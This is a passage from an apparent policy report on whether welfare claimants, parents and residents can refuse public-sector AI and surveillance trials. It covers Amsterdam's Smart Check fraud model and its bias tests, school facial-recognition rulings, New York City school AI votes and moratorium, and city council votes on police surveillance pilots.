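The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. If caseworkers had been wrongly suspicious of some group, the model could learn the same bias. The past cases were also unrepresentative of ordinary applications. More than 50% were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. A model trained on such data is likely to flag too many people. The city also admitted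 that staff had applied the label subjectively.

### The bias found before launch

The city first tested its Smart Check model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for anyone, and investigators rechecked the files it had flagged. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. It had no data on nationality or gender, so other inputs must have been proxies for them.

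Whether a model counts as biased depends on the measure. Lighthouse published these figures for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Among people with nothing to investigate, share it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Among people it flagged, share with nothing to investigate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

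The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures, but flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken, so they fared worse on the last. The measures conflict because an imperfect model cannot be equal on all of them when one group has a larger share of applicants worth investigating. Judging from the figures, that share was about 60% for the non-Dutch applicants in these data and 47% for the Dutch. The city chose the second measure, the share of each group wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

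To close the gap, the city's data scientists reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others. If each case normally counts as 1, a justified investigation of someone with a non-Western nationality might now count as 0.8, and one of someone with a Western nationality as 1.2. The team did the opposite for investigations that had found nothing. This made the retrained model less likely to associate traits common among migrants with suspicion.

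On the earlier data, this nearly removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. But the first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and they now fared even worse compared with non-parents. The city had not checked for this. In its internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers, so officials thought it was ready for live use.

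The city had also run the bias test on its own caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### What the Participation Council objected to

Article 47 of the Participation Act, the Dutch social assistance law, requires every municipality to make rules for involving claimants in how it carries out the law. Amsterdam involved them through its Participation Council, which could advise the city on welfare policy whether or not officials had asked.

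City staff presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021, two years after design work had begun. According to openresearch.amsterdam, they explained its purpose, the data and variables it used, the bias analysis and how it would change caseworkers' work. Two more meetings followed. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s, told journalists that "everyone was against it".

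In a letter of March 2022, the council advised the city to stop the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. The council had three main objections. It thought that treating characteristics such as year of birth as signs of fraud was discriminatory. It also believed the city was using too much personal data to catch very few people, since only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. Finally, it objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

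The 3% figure is plausible. If caseworkers flag about 7% of people and more than half of those investigations find nothing, roughly 3% of cases have a real problem. On that estimate, the 1,600 applications in the later trial would have contained about 50 such cases, and the city had to process everyone's data to look for them.

The developers then reduced the number of variables, removing age among others. The council did not think this was enough and stopped working with the city on the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have approved Smart Check. He thought its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. They had some reason to fear one, because the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud after using an algorithm to profile them.

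The advice was not binding, and the city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project. The elected city council could have intervened, but its members learned of the trial only in March 2023, the month it was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, said they were "being informed" and not asked to vote. In *Contestable Camera Cars*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 Amsterdam civil servants who worked with AI and found a similar weakness. They concluded that public participation has problems of representation and that cities should connect their AI systems to existing democratic practices.

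The city abolished the Participation Council in February 2024 after an evaluation found that the arrangement was not working properly, according to a notice by Gemeente Amsterdam (2024), the city government. Its successor, the Participation Act Advisory Council, also gives advice on request and on its own initiative, under an ordinance by Gemeente Amsterdam (2025). *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025) reserves at least six of the council's maximum of 12 seats for claimants or their organisations. Claimants are therefore guaranteed seats but still cannot stop a trial.

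### The live trial

The pilot ran from April to August 2023 according to the city's page, or between June and August according to Lighthouse. Smart Check scored every incoming application, and enforcement staff checked each flagged file before anyone investigated it.

Smart Check did worse than the tests had predicted. It was supposed to flag fewer people than caseworkers did, but it flagged more, and it was no better than they were at finding applications that needed a closer look. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than non-Dutch applicants, which reversed the bias of the first model. Lighthouse also found that the model wrongly flagged applicants with children more often.

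Lighthouse thought the excess flags came from a threshold that was too low, which the city could easily have fixed. It found the reversed bias harder to explain. The reweighting may have been fitted too closely to the earlier applicants, who may have differed from those of 2023.

The city's account of its evaluation is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse's finding on performance is more convincing because the journalists published their method and data, but neither comparison with caseworkers is very strong. MIT Technology Review reported that a human reviewed the same applications, but Lighthouse found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' selection, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. The Algorithm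 Register describes staff who handled each file after the model had labelled it, which is not an independent second opinion.

The city had reason to call the bias result inconclusive. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and Smart Check wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men and 98 of the 800 women, then it wrongly flagged women about 22% more often. Even if the model treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. The same gap would be stronger evidence of bias if the model made more wrong flags.

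De Koning and others wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. In early November 2023, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights researcher who had advised the city on its AI systems, recommended ending the project. He argued that the city risked automating unequal treatment and had not shown that Smart Check was useful or necessary enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The elected council held a technical session on the results in March 2024 and agreed with his decision in April.

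The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The total is uncertain because existing teams did much of the work.

### Would a veto have been better?

The claimants and the alderman both came to oppose the model, but for different reasons. The Participation Council rejected the idea of scoring applicants, and even an accurate, unbiased model would have used everyone's data to find a few wrong applications. The alderman stopped this model because it performed poorly. If the trial had gone well, the city would probably have continued despite the same objections.

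The bias partly vindicates the council. Van der Vliet said her group had not wanted the pilot partly because the computer system might discriminate. But the council had worried about the model's input variables, and the live trial showed bias even though the city had removed the ones it considered suspect. Some of the bias was against Dutch nationals, the opposite of what most people would have expected after the earlier Dutch scandals.

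A veto in March 2022 would have prevented the extra investigations of 2023, but not wrongful investigations in general, since caseworkers would have continued to choose whom to investigate, with a bias against the same two groups. Van der Vliet said the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, criticised the city for stopping and going back to a process it knew to be biased.

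The savings from a veto would also have been modest. By March 2022 the city had been working on Smart Check for more than two years, so it had already spent some of the €535,000. If the forecast of €2.4 million a year had been right, the project would have paid for itself in about three months. IJmker thought the city could have spent the money on staff to make personal contact with residents.

The city might have lost knowledge, since researchers have seldom been able to study such systems in use. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency's system based on five years of real decisions, describes how few independent evaluations of deployed welfare and employment AI exist. Amsterdam's trial showed that a model could pass a careful bias test and then fail on new applicants, which other cities would want to know before buying a similar system.

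However, most of that knowledge did not require a live trial. The city could have repeated its earlier method, run the reweighted model on the 2023 applications and had investigators recheck the flagged files without telling caseworkers. It would probably have seen the excess of flags and the reversed bias, and no applicant would have had to produce bank statements because of a faulty score. Caseworkers could have made their own selection from the same files, giving the city the comparison it lacked. Such a test could not have shown how staff respond to the model's labels, and rechecking a file may uncover less than a full investigation. But the city would have lost less than through a veto on the whole project, which in March 2022 would have come two months before the first test results revealed the bias of both the model and the caseworkers.

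A veto on live scoring would therefore have served Amsterdam's claimants better than advice, provided that the city could still test the model without consequences. The veto would not have affected other software. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to help but had not applied. Amsterdam does have a tool with a related aim, which combines data on low-income households so that everyone eligible for assistance can get it, according to the Algorithm Register's *DIAfragma*. The Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool* describes another, which has selected requests that qualify for local tax relief since July 2025, with a member of staff making the final decision. These tools also process poor residents' data, but a positive result leads to financial help rather than an investigation.

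The city has been slow to act on what it learned about its caseworkers. By March 2025 it had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter drafted for the elected council in 2024, describes a planned pilot that would add random checks to those that staff make because something looks wrong. Random checks would show how often errors occur among people nobody suspects. They would also have given Smart Check much better training data than 3,400 cases that caseworkers had already picked out.

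### Rotterdam and more recent trials

Rotterdam had no trial like Amsterdam's. It used a fraud model to score real welfare recipients between 2017 and 2021, according to *rotterdam risk score*, an online project based on the model. Hundreds of people a year were investigated because of their scores, and few knew they had been scored, according to Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*. The city told Lighthouse that it had never tested whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. In Lighthouse's own tests, a financially struggling non-Dutch mother had one of the highest-risk profiles, and her score was higher still if she was young and spoke little Dutch (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025). Rotterdam's claimants were therefore exposed to the risk for years, compared with a few months in Amsterdam, and the public learned the details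 only from outsiders. In 2023 the privacy regulator raised concerns that Rotterdam was building a new version, but the city's executive denied that it was (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2023).

There seems to be no welfare trial from 2025 or 2026 with both claimant consultation and public results, so nobody can yet say whether Amsterdam's experience is typical. The Guardian reported that British officials dropped two AI proofs of concept, one to help staff steer jobseekers into work and another to speed up disability payments, but neither was meant to detect fraud. *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* (Saxena, Chambers and colleagues, 2025) found limited evidence that involving the public in design leads to responsible AI, and warned of "pseudo-participation". Amsterdam's consultation was better than that because it changed the model's inputs, but the people consulted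 had asked the city not to build the model.

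## What say do parents and pupils have over AI trials in schools?

Parents and pupils rarely have formal power to refuse an AI trial in their school. Legislators, regulators, judges and school boards have stopped several such projects, usually after families or campaigners complained. Some families can opt their own child out, which works better for a chatbot than for a camera at the school gate.

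### Lockport's cameras and New York's ban

In 2018 the school district in Lockport, a small city in New York State, bought a facial recognition system with about $1.4 million from a state technology grant. The software would compare faces on camera with a list of people barred from school buildings, such as sex offenders and suspended staff, and scan for guns. The district was installing cameras at Lockport High School by July, according to Newsday's *New York bans facial recognition in schools* (2023).

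Some parents objected that the system would scan every child to find a handful of adults. The state education department approved it in November 2019, after the district agreed to keep pupils off the list, and the district switched it on in January 2020. That June, the New York Civil Liberties Union sued the department on behalf of Lockport parents to force it to withdraw its approval. While the case was pending, legislators passed a statewide moratorium in July, and the governor signed it in December.

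The law went much further than the parents' complaint. It barred public, private and charter schools from using any biometric technology, including fingerprint readers, except where education law required it or to identify employees who had consented (Moreira and Fallon, *Update on the Commissioner of Education's Determination*, 2023). Even districts whose parents liked fingerprint readers could no longer use them. The state's school boards association had objected to the ban, according to *New York Lifts Ban on Biometric Technologies in K-12 Schools* (2023), published by the Security Industry Association, the trade body for security companies.

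The legislature also ordered a study, in which the state's technology office warned in August 2023 that facial recognition might wrongly flag children, women and people of colour more often than others. The study also cited research showing that 70% of school shooters between 1980 and 2019 were current pupils. Lockport's cameras could not have flagged such a pupil, because the district had agreed to leave pupils off the list. That concession won the state's approval but removed much of the safety case for the system.

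On 27 September 2023 the education commissioner, Betty Rosa, barred every school in the state from buying or using facial recognition. Schools may decide locally on other biometric tools if they consider privacy, civil rights, effectiveness and "parental input", according to Newsday. The security industry could therefore describe the order as the end of a ban. For fingerprint readers and similar tools, parents have at most a right to be consulted.

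### Why Swedish families' consent did not count

Anderstorp upper secondary school in Skellefteå, northern Sweden, got consent from pupils and their guardians before testing facial recognition, and left out anyone who did not want to take part. For a few weeks, it used a camera and facial recognition software to record which of 22 pupils had come to class. The school board said that taking the register took ten minutes of each class and that automating it would save 17,280 hours of work, according to *How to interpret Sweden's first GDPR fine on facial recognition in school*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The board was considering making the system permanent.

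The Swedish data protection authority learned of the trial from media reports and opened an audit. In August 2019 it fined the municipality 200,000 kronor, about €20,000. This was its first fine under the General Data Protection Regulation.

The regulation prohibits the use of biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent, which must be freely given. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection found that consent was not freely given here because of a "clear imbalance" between the pupils and the school, according to its *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine*. Pupils depend on their school for grades, which affect their chances of further study or work. Taking the register is also a form of monitoring that pupils cannot normally refuse. A pupil who disliked the camera might have agreed to avoid seeming difficult. The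 authority did not need to show that anyone had felt this pressure, because the relationship itself made the consent invalid.

The authority also found that the school had processed more data than it needed to take a register, as Hunton's *Swedish Data Protection Authority Issues First Fine Under GDPR* reports. The school had not properly assessed the risks or consulted the authority beforehand. If it had, the authority could have stopped the trial before the camera recorded anyone, instead of fining the municipality afterwards.

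The ruling is awkward for the families who wanted to take part, because their agreement made no difference. A more carefully worded consent form would not have helped. The school would have needed a different legal basis or a less intrusive way of counting the 22 pupils.

### The gates in Marseille and Nice

In France, campaigners went to court over a similar plan. The region of Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur wanted facial recognition at the entrances of two high schools, Ampère in Marseille and Les Eucalyptus in Nice, to help staff admit only authorised people. Its partners were the schools and the technology company Cisco. The region's president asked the CNIL, the French data protection authority, for help in October 2017. The regional council approved the trial on 14 December 2018 without the CNIL's authorisation, according to Hogan Lovells' *Facial recognition challenged by French administrative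 court*.

In February 2019, four organisations asked the administrative court in Marseille to annul the region's decision to try facial recognition in high schools. They were the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, the human rights league (Ligue des droits de l'Homme), a teaching union and the local federation of parents' councils. They argued that the region had not assessed the risks beforehand, that no law provided for facial recognition and that the system was out of proportion to its purpose. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme (2020) says that the region intended to extend the system to all its high schools.

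The CNIL refused the installation in October 2019, according to *La CNIL refuse l'installation de caméras à comparaison faciale dans des lycées* (2022), from INA, the French national audiovisual archive. In February 2020 the court annulled the region's decision on two main grounds, summarised in Statewatch's *First Success Against Facial Recognition in France*: the region had no power to take the decision, which belonged to the schools, and pupils could not freely consent because the school has authority over them. The court added that the region had not shown why badges, with ordinary cameras if necessary, would not be enough.

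The first ground alone would have left the schools free to approve the gates themselves. Parents and pupils would then have had some say, because they elect representatives to the governing board of a French high school. But under the second ground, the board could not have relied on consent either. The claimants needed a lawyer and a year to win the ruling, but it gave pupils more protection than a vote on the board would have, because it applies whatever their representatives want.

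### How New York City's school board votes on AI

New York City's school board, the Panel for Educational Policy, votes on the education department's larger contracts. The mayor appoints most of the members, and others represent the boroughs and parent councils. Pupils have two seats but no vote. A contract needs 13 votes in favour however many members attend, so an absence or abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

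In March 2025 the panel still typically approved contracts easily, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC education panel holds up $517 million in IT spending* (2025). Contracts that involved AI, or that people associated with it, have had a harder time:

| Meeting | Contract | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | AI reading tutor from EPS Learning, $1.9 million | The department withdrew it hours before the vote |
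| October 2025 | EPS's tutor Amira, and products from Lumi and Kiddom | Not approved |
| April 2026 | Age of Learning, early reading and maths software | Rejected |
| April 2026 | Kaplan, digital learning products, $500,000 | Approved |
| August 2026 | Oracle, support for help centres, $1.65 million | Failed with 9 votes for, 6 against and 2 abstentions |
| September 2026 | The same Oracle contract | Passed with 16 votes for, 4 against and 2 abstentions |

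New York City first withdrew a proposal, for a $1.9 million AI reading tutor, after objections from its elected financial watchdog, not from parents, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC withdraws $1.9 million proposal for AI reading tutor* (2024). By the following autumn, parents were leading the opposition. That October, the city's Panel for Educational Policy (PEP) did not approve several AI contracts, according to *AI contracts did not get approved last night at the PEP* (Haimson, 2025). Leonie Haimson, a privacy campaigner who sat on the education department's AI working group, wrote that officials had refused to give the group a list of the AI products already in schools, citing non-disclosure agreements with the vendors.

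The department put three of the rejected vendors' products back on the agenda in December. In *Letter to PEP members on why they should vote down AI products* (2025), Haimson pointed out that the EPS tutor records children's voices, which count as sensitive biometric data. In her view, the state's advice on parental input, which grew out of the Lockport dispute, should also cover reading lessons. Despite the October refusal, Amira was still in the city's schools in September 2026.

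More than 100 people testified at the April 2026 meeting, most of them against any AI in the classroom. The panel still approved two of the three educational technology contracts, according to Chalkbeat's *The AI rebellion grows in NYC*. It rejected Age of Learning's contract, although the company's representative told members that teachers could turn the software off at any point. The panel's chair, Greg Faulkner, said afterwards that it had received no briefings on AI research.

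The panel did not always refuse the contracts with the most AI. Age of Learning's contract reportedly contained no AI products, only an optional feature that could generate recommendations. Kaplan, which had recently added AI to its test preparation, got its contract. Officials said that the Oracle deal included no AI tools, but scepticism about AI spending and data privacy helped to defeat it, according to Chalkbeat's *AI backlash hits NYC school IT systems*. Members reversed that decision a month later, after officials warned of disruption to a staff help centre and an enrolment centre that takes about 1,000 calls a day, as Zimmerman (2026) reports in *Oracle deal wins NYC school board approval*.

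Voting on contracts is also a poor way to control features added to software the schools already have. Haimson complained in NYC Public School Parents' *Last night at the PEP, we defeated another AI product* (2026) that Google's Gemini chatbot was offering to help children write and draw when they logged in to their school laptops.

### From contract votes to a moratorium

A coalition of parents, educators and advocates rallied in April 2026 for a two-year moratorium on AI in New York City schools, according to Touré (2026), in *Mamdani allies urge him to issue moratorium on AI in schools*. The city shelved plans for an AI-focused high school the same month. In June, 29 of the 51 city council members signed a letter to the mayor complaining that officials had not involved parents and teachers enough, as GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026) reports. The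 education department had received about 6,500 comments on its draft guidance.

On 2 September Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for pupils from the age of two to about 14. It affects nearly 600,000 pupils, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). The city also banned companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, for every age group. Parents had asked for a two-year moratorium covering more grades. The mayor's administration can also end the moratorium without asking them.

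New York City high schools can apply to join five AI pilots, which may include up to 50,000 pupils in total and no more than five classes per school. Families of pupils in a pilot class will receive guidance, but the published policy does not offer them an opt-out. In April 2027, a coalition that includes pupils and parent leaders will recommend what to do next. Each pupil may take part in only one pilot, under a teacher's supervision. One tool, Edia, coaches pupils through maths problems for up to 20 minutes a week. The school system was still developing a "limited evaluation plan" after it had chosen the tools, according to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*.

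Parents also have trouble finding out what they might object to. The city said it was discontinuing 38 programs or disabling their AI features, but did not name them. Reporters needed more than a month to get the list, which included a chatbot built by the education department, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026). Several companies said their products did not use the prohibited kind of AI. *NYC paused AI in its classrooms* (2026), by the civic technology group BetaNYC, found no published way for parents to complain or appeal, and no directory of the tools in each school. The school system advises families to ask the principal.

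The school board in Portland, Oregon, paused generative AI in June, after a month-old parents' group began attending board meetings, according to Willamette Week's *School Board Pauses Generative Artificial Intelligence in PPS* (2026). In New Mexico, the Santa Fe and Los Alamos districts cited pupils' privacy when they declined to use Amira for reading assessments, although the state required it, as Robbins (2026) reports in *School Districts Push Back Against State-Required AI Reading Assessments*. Los Angeles barred all its pupils from AI tools on school devices for the 2026–27 school year.

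The parents who attend these meetings may not be typical. In a September 2026 survey by the National Parents Union, 77% of parents wanted public schools to teach pupils to use AI tools effectively, according to Rubin, in *Survey*. Parents can want this and still want a pause on a particular product, but a full ban could frustrate many families.

### Who can opt out

An individual opt-out would let each family decide. This is feasible for an AI tutor or chatbot because the software works with one pupil at a time, usually through an account. If a parent objects, the teacher can give the child a worksheet while the others log in, and the company gets no data about that child.

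A camera that searches for people on a watchlist would have to scan a child to identify her as someone whose parents had opted out. The French gates were an intermediate case, since a school could have used badges to admit pupils who had not enrolled their faces. Pupils in Skellefteå could also opt out. The authorities in both places still rejected the arrangement, because pupils who could refuse did not necessarily feel free to do so.

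When a child is opted out of an AI tutor, she may miss practice or feedback that her classmates get, and her teacher has to prepare two lessons. Opting out also requires knowing which products contain AI, and New York officials have admitted that they have little hard data on how much AI their schools use, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026).

US federal law does not give parents a general right to opt out of classroom software. A school can share pupils' records with its contractors without asking parents, and federal guidance lets schools consent on behalf of parents of children under 13 when the use is purely educational. Opt-outs therefore depend on the district or the state. In April a member of New York's panel suggested copying a recent Los Angeles school board resolution that would limit computer use and potentially let parents opt out. The AI ban that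 Los Angeles imposed in September removed the need for an opt-out from AI tools there, at least for this school year. In 2026 the big districts mostly responded to objections by switching tools off for everyone, so parents did not have to opt out but could not choose to keep the tools.

No district appears to have published figures on how many families opt out of an AI tool, or which families do. The closest comparison is New York's standardised tests. In 2015, at the height of a parents' boycott, about 20% of eligible pupils across the state refused the tests. The state found that those who refused were more likely to be white and to live in districts with less poverty. In New York City, where most pupils are neither white nor well off, fewer than 2% refused. A boycott backed by a strong campaign is not quite the same as opting out of an AI maths tutor, but if AI opt-outs followed the same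 pattern, the pupils who stayed in a pilot would be disproportionately poor, and its results would be harder to apply to other pupils.

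## Who speaks for the community, and how many votes are enough?

The US surveillance ordinances grew out of a campaign called Community Control Over Police Surveillance. The ACLU's model bill gives control to the elected council, but it does not specify which residents count as the community or how many votes it takes to stop a trial. Those questions depend on city charters and ordinary voting procedure, so a pilot can go ahead in one city even if most council members oppose it, and fail in another even if half of them support it.

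### What happens when the vote falls short

| Police trial | Vote | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, October 2026: 30 licence-plate readers for three months | 9–6 for a veto | Opponents needed 10 of 15 votes | The trial went ahead |
| Minneapolis, July 2026: drones sent to emergency calls for 75 days | 6–6 on approval | A tie defeats the motion | The trial did not start |
| Denver, May 2025: two more years of 111 licence-plate readers | 12–0 against | The council votes only on larger contracts | The contract failed, but the mayor kept the pilot going |
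| Sanford, Maine, autumn 2025: licence-plate readers for 60 days | Unanimous to cancel | The council could undo its own approval | The trial did not go ahead |

In Los Angeles, a board appointed by the mayor sets police policy, according to Council District 13's newsletter *Who Controls LAPD?* (2026). Under section 245 of the city charter, a board's decision is final unless two-thirds of the council votes to take it up, according to a motion by council member Yaroslavsky (2026). Opponents of the licence-plate readers therefore needed ten votes twice, first to review the pilot and then to veto it. The review passed by 10 to 4 on 6 October, according to MyNewsLA's *LA City Council to Consider Review of Police Camera Contracts* (2026). Three weeks later the veto got nine votes, one short. Marqueece Harris-Dawson, the council president, had co-sponsored the motion for a review but opposed the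 veto, according to MyNewsLA's *Divided Council Approves License Plate-Reader Pilot Program for LA* (2026).

The council can veto a board's decision but generally cannot amend it, according to LA Watchdog's *The LA Charter That Keeps on Giving*, an opinion column. Hugo Soto-Martinez, who led the opposition, was mainly asking for conditions: an outside audit of how police had used the data in the past, board oversight of any sharing, and tighter limits on which staff had access. The council could not write these into the pilot. It could only send the whole decision back and hope the board added them, so a member who wanted both the cameras and the conditions could not vote for both.

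A high threshold stops the council from reopening every decision that the city's boards make, and the commissioners probably know more about policing than most council members. But the threshold also lets six of the 15 elected council members protect a decision made by unelected commissioners. Soto-Martinez's office backed a ballot measure that would have let the council set police policy itself. The council approved the measure by 10 to 5, then dropped it about two weeks later by 8 to 6, according to Council District 13's *No LAPD Reform, expanded City Council, or significant charter changes* (2026). The office blamed lobbying by the police union.

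In Minneapolis, the city council had to approve a free trial offered by the drone maker Skydio before it could start. Drones would fly to emergency calls and send live video to dispatchers, who could then decide whether officers needed to go (MPR News, 2026). The council split 6 to 6, so the trial was not approved. Twelve members voted, although the day's agenda, reproduced in *Ward 11 Scorecard* (Whiting, 2026), lists 13. Jamal Osman had previously supported the trial but voted against it because of Skydio's work for the Israeli military, according to sUAS News' *'Eyes in the sky'* (2026). With his vote it would have passed 7 to 5.

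Each city would have reached the opposite result under the other's rule. In Los Angeles, a motion to approve the cameras would have failed because nine of the 15 members opposed them. In Minneapolis, opponents would have needed nine of 13 votes to stop the drones, and they had six.

Denver's unanimous vote had the least effect of the four. The mayor's office wanted to add $666,000 to its pilot contract with Flock Safety, which required council approval because it exceeded the $500,000 threshold. Council members worried that police forces working with federal immigration authorities might get the data. The mayor's office then withdrew its support and asked the council to vote no, according to Axios' *Denver's controversial license plate reader extension rejected*. It also said it would extend the existing pilot while a task force gathered public feedback. The council had rejected a large contract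 but had not stopped the use of the cameras, and an extension under $500,000 would not need its approval. The 12–0 result also exaggerates the conflict, since the mayor's office had asked for a no vote.

Sanford's council approved a trial of Flock cameras after police located a stolen car. It cancelled the trial after residents and council members raised concerns about data sharing and misidentification, according to Ban the Cams' *Sanford City Council reverses course on AI-enabled roadside cameras* (2025), a campaign site's summary of a newspaper report. A council can generally withdraw permission by the same kind of vote that gave it, at least until a contract commits the city. A British licensing authority, however, cannot withdraw its consent to a driverless taxi service once it has consented.

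### Who comes to the hearing

Nearly 50 people signed up to speak at the Minneapolis committee hearing on police drones on 8 July, and the audience filled the council chamber and an overflow room (Ibrahim, 2026, *Minneapolis police drone debate draws packed crowds concerned about privacy*). Forty people spoke, none of them in favour (Spokesman-Recorder, 2026, *40 Speak Out, Zero in Favor*). In the 165 pages of written comments, a minority supported the drones, hoping they would catch people dumping rubbish or running illegal car-stripping shops.

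The 40 speakers, all opposed to the drones, almost certainly did not reflect the range of opinion in any large city. Even if only one resident in ten had supported the drones, 40 speakers chosen at random would have included at least one supporter more than 98% of the time.

The best research on who speaks at local hearings is about housing. For *Neighborhood Defenders* (2019), the political scientists Katherine Levine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer collected the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in 97 cities and towns in the Boston area and matched the speakers to voter records. The speakers were older than other voters, and more likely to be men, homeowners and long-standing residents. About 63% opposed the proposed housing, and only about 15% supported it. Yet in a 2010 referendum, 58% of Massachusetts voters chose to keep a state law that makes affordable housing easier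 to build. The same researchers later found that speakers were little more representative when meetings moved online during the pandemic, so the model bill's provision for online testimony may not make hearings much more representative.

Surveillance hearings may attract a different crowd. Homeowners often speak to protect their property, whereas many of the speakers in Minneapolis distrusted a police department with a record of racial discrimination. But the selection problem is similar, because people with a strong objection are more likely to attend than people who mildly like the idea.

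Polls tend to show more support for police technology than hearings do. In a Pew Research Center survey of US adults in November 2021, 46% thought widespread police use of facial recognition would be good for society, 27% thought it would be bad, and the rest were unsure. A national question about facial recognition cannot show what Minneapolis residents thought of Skydio's drones. Polls also count a weak preference the same as a strong one. A north Minneapolis resident who had spent the winter under federal drones during an immigration crackdown had more at stake than someone who would never see a drone, and a hearing lets her say so.

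Public opposition does not always change a council's decision. In December 2025, five of San Diego's nine council members voted to keep the city's licence-plate readers while objectors held up signs in the chamber, according to Times of San Diego's *City Council backs SDPD surveillance policies despite opposition* (2025). Opponents sometimes win without any vote. New York's police gave up a robot dog in 2021 after videos of it spread online and members of Congress joined the criticism. They had already used it about half a dozen times, including at a public housing building. Southerland doubts that the outcry would have succeeded without the previous summer's protests against police violence, so public anger may be an unreliable substitute for a formal power.

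### The city and the neighbourhood

The Los Angeles cameras were to go up in Council District 3, which includes Encino, Tarzana and Woodland Hills. Its council member, Bob Blumenfield, opposed the veto. He offered to support a separate review of the policy but did not want to delay a pilot that had taken so long to prepare. With one more vote for the veto, council members from other districts would have overruled the area's own representative.

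By contrast, Soto-Martinez's District 13 declined a donation of licence-plate readers for Western Avenue in November and began considering cameras without the technology, according to LAist's *LAPD’s plan to install license plate readers on Western Avenue hits roadblock* (2026). A district could therefore keep out donated readers, although nine council members could not stop a pilot in another district.

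Letting each district decide seems fair, since its residents live with the cameras, but the whole city has a good claim to a say when a tool builds a shared database. A nurse who lives in District 13 and works in Encino would have her journeys recorded there every working day, although her own district had rejected the cameras. Council member Eunisses Hernandez also warned that the system could put immigrant families at risk, and those families live all over the city. The city's claim is weaker for an essay-marking pilot in two schools, which affects almost nobody outside them.

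In Minneapolis, a council member and a resident of the same ward disagreed about a proposed drone trial. The drones would have flown from a fire station in north Minneapolis, according to North News' *Controversial drone pilot program dies after deadlocked City Council vote*. LaTrisha Vetaw, who represents Ward 4 in that part of the city, proposed the trial partly to deal with illegal dumping in the area. Sarah Heller, a Ward 4 resident, told the hearing that a drone would do nothing about dumping and that her part of town had already suffered a lot of police abuse.

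No poll of the ward seems to exist, so nobody can say which side spoke for more residents. Some opponents elsewhere in the city cared mostly about Skydio's military and immigration contracts, and they may have helped block a trial whether or not north Minneapolis wanted it. A vote can show when the area hosting a trial disagrees with the wider community. In the Florida Keys in 2016, the county voted for a trial of genetically modified mosquitoes, but the suburb chosen to host it voted against.

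### Commissions, service users and referendums

A standing commission can study a tool for months, whereas a speaker at a hearing gets a few minutes. The commission's conclusions depend heavily on who sits on it and what its job is. The police commissioners in Los Angeles approved licence-plate readers, while Oakland's privacy commission recommended a two-year halt to the same technology. Southerland describes the advisory bodies under the surveillance ordinances as "ostensibly" drawn from the communities that police watch. A mayor who appoints the members can choose people who are unlikely to object.

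Bodies of service users, such as Amsterdam's Participation Council, know the service first-hand. But they are less well placed to weigh the interests of other people, including taxpayers, and the few claimants who organise may not share the views of the many who never attend a meeting.

A referendum is the most obvious remedy for the bias that the housing researchers found, because it reaches people who would never go to a hearing. But it is a poor fit for pilots. A 75-day trial would normally be over before a city could organise a ballot, and voters can usually only say yes or no to a fixed text. Voters also do not necessarily want more control. In 2024, San Francisco voters chose to let the police start using new tools without the supervisors' approval.

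### Choosing residents by sample

Organisers can also recruit a cross-section of residents, so that the result depends less on who has the time to attend or is angry enough to. *AI in Local Government* (2026) describes how ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, did this for council services between November 2025 and May 2026. The programme hired a research agency, Hopkins Van Mil, which recruited 95 people from Cambridgeshire who broadly reflected the UK population.

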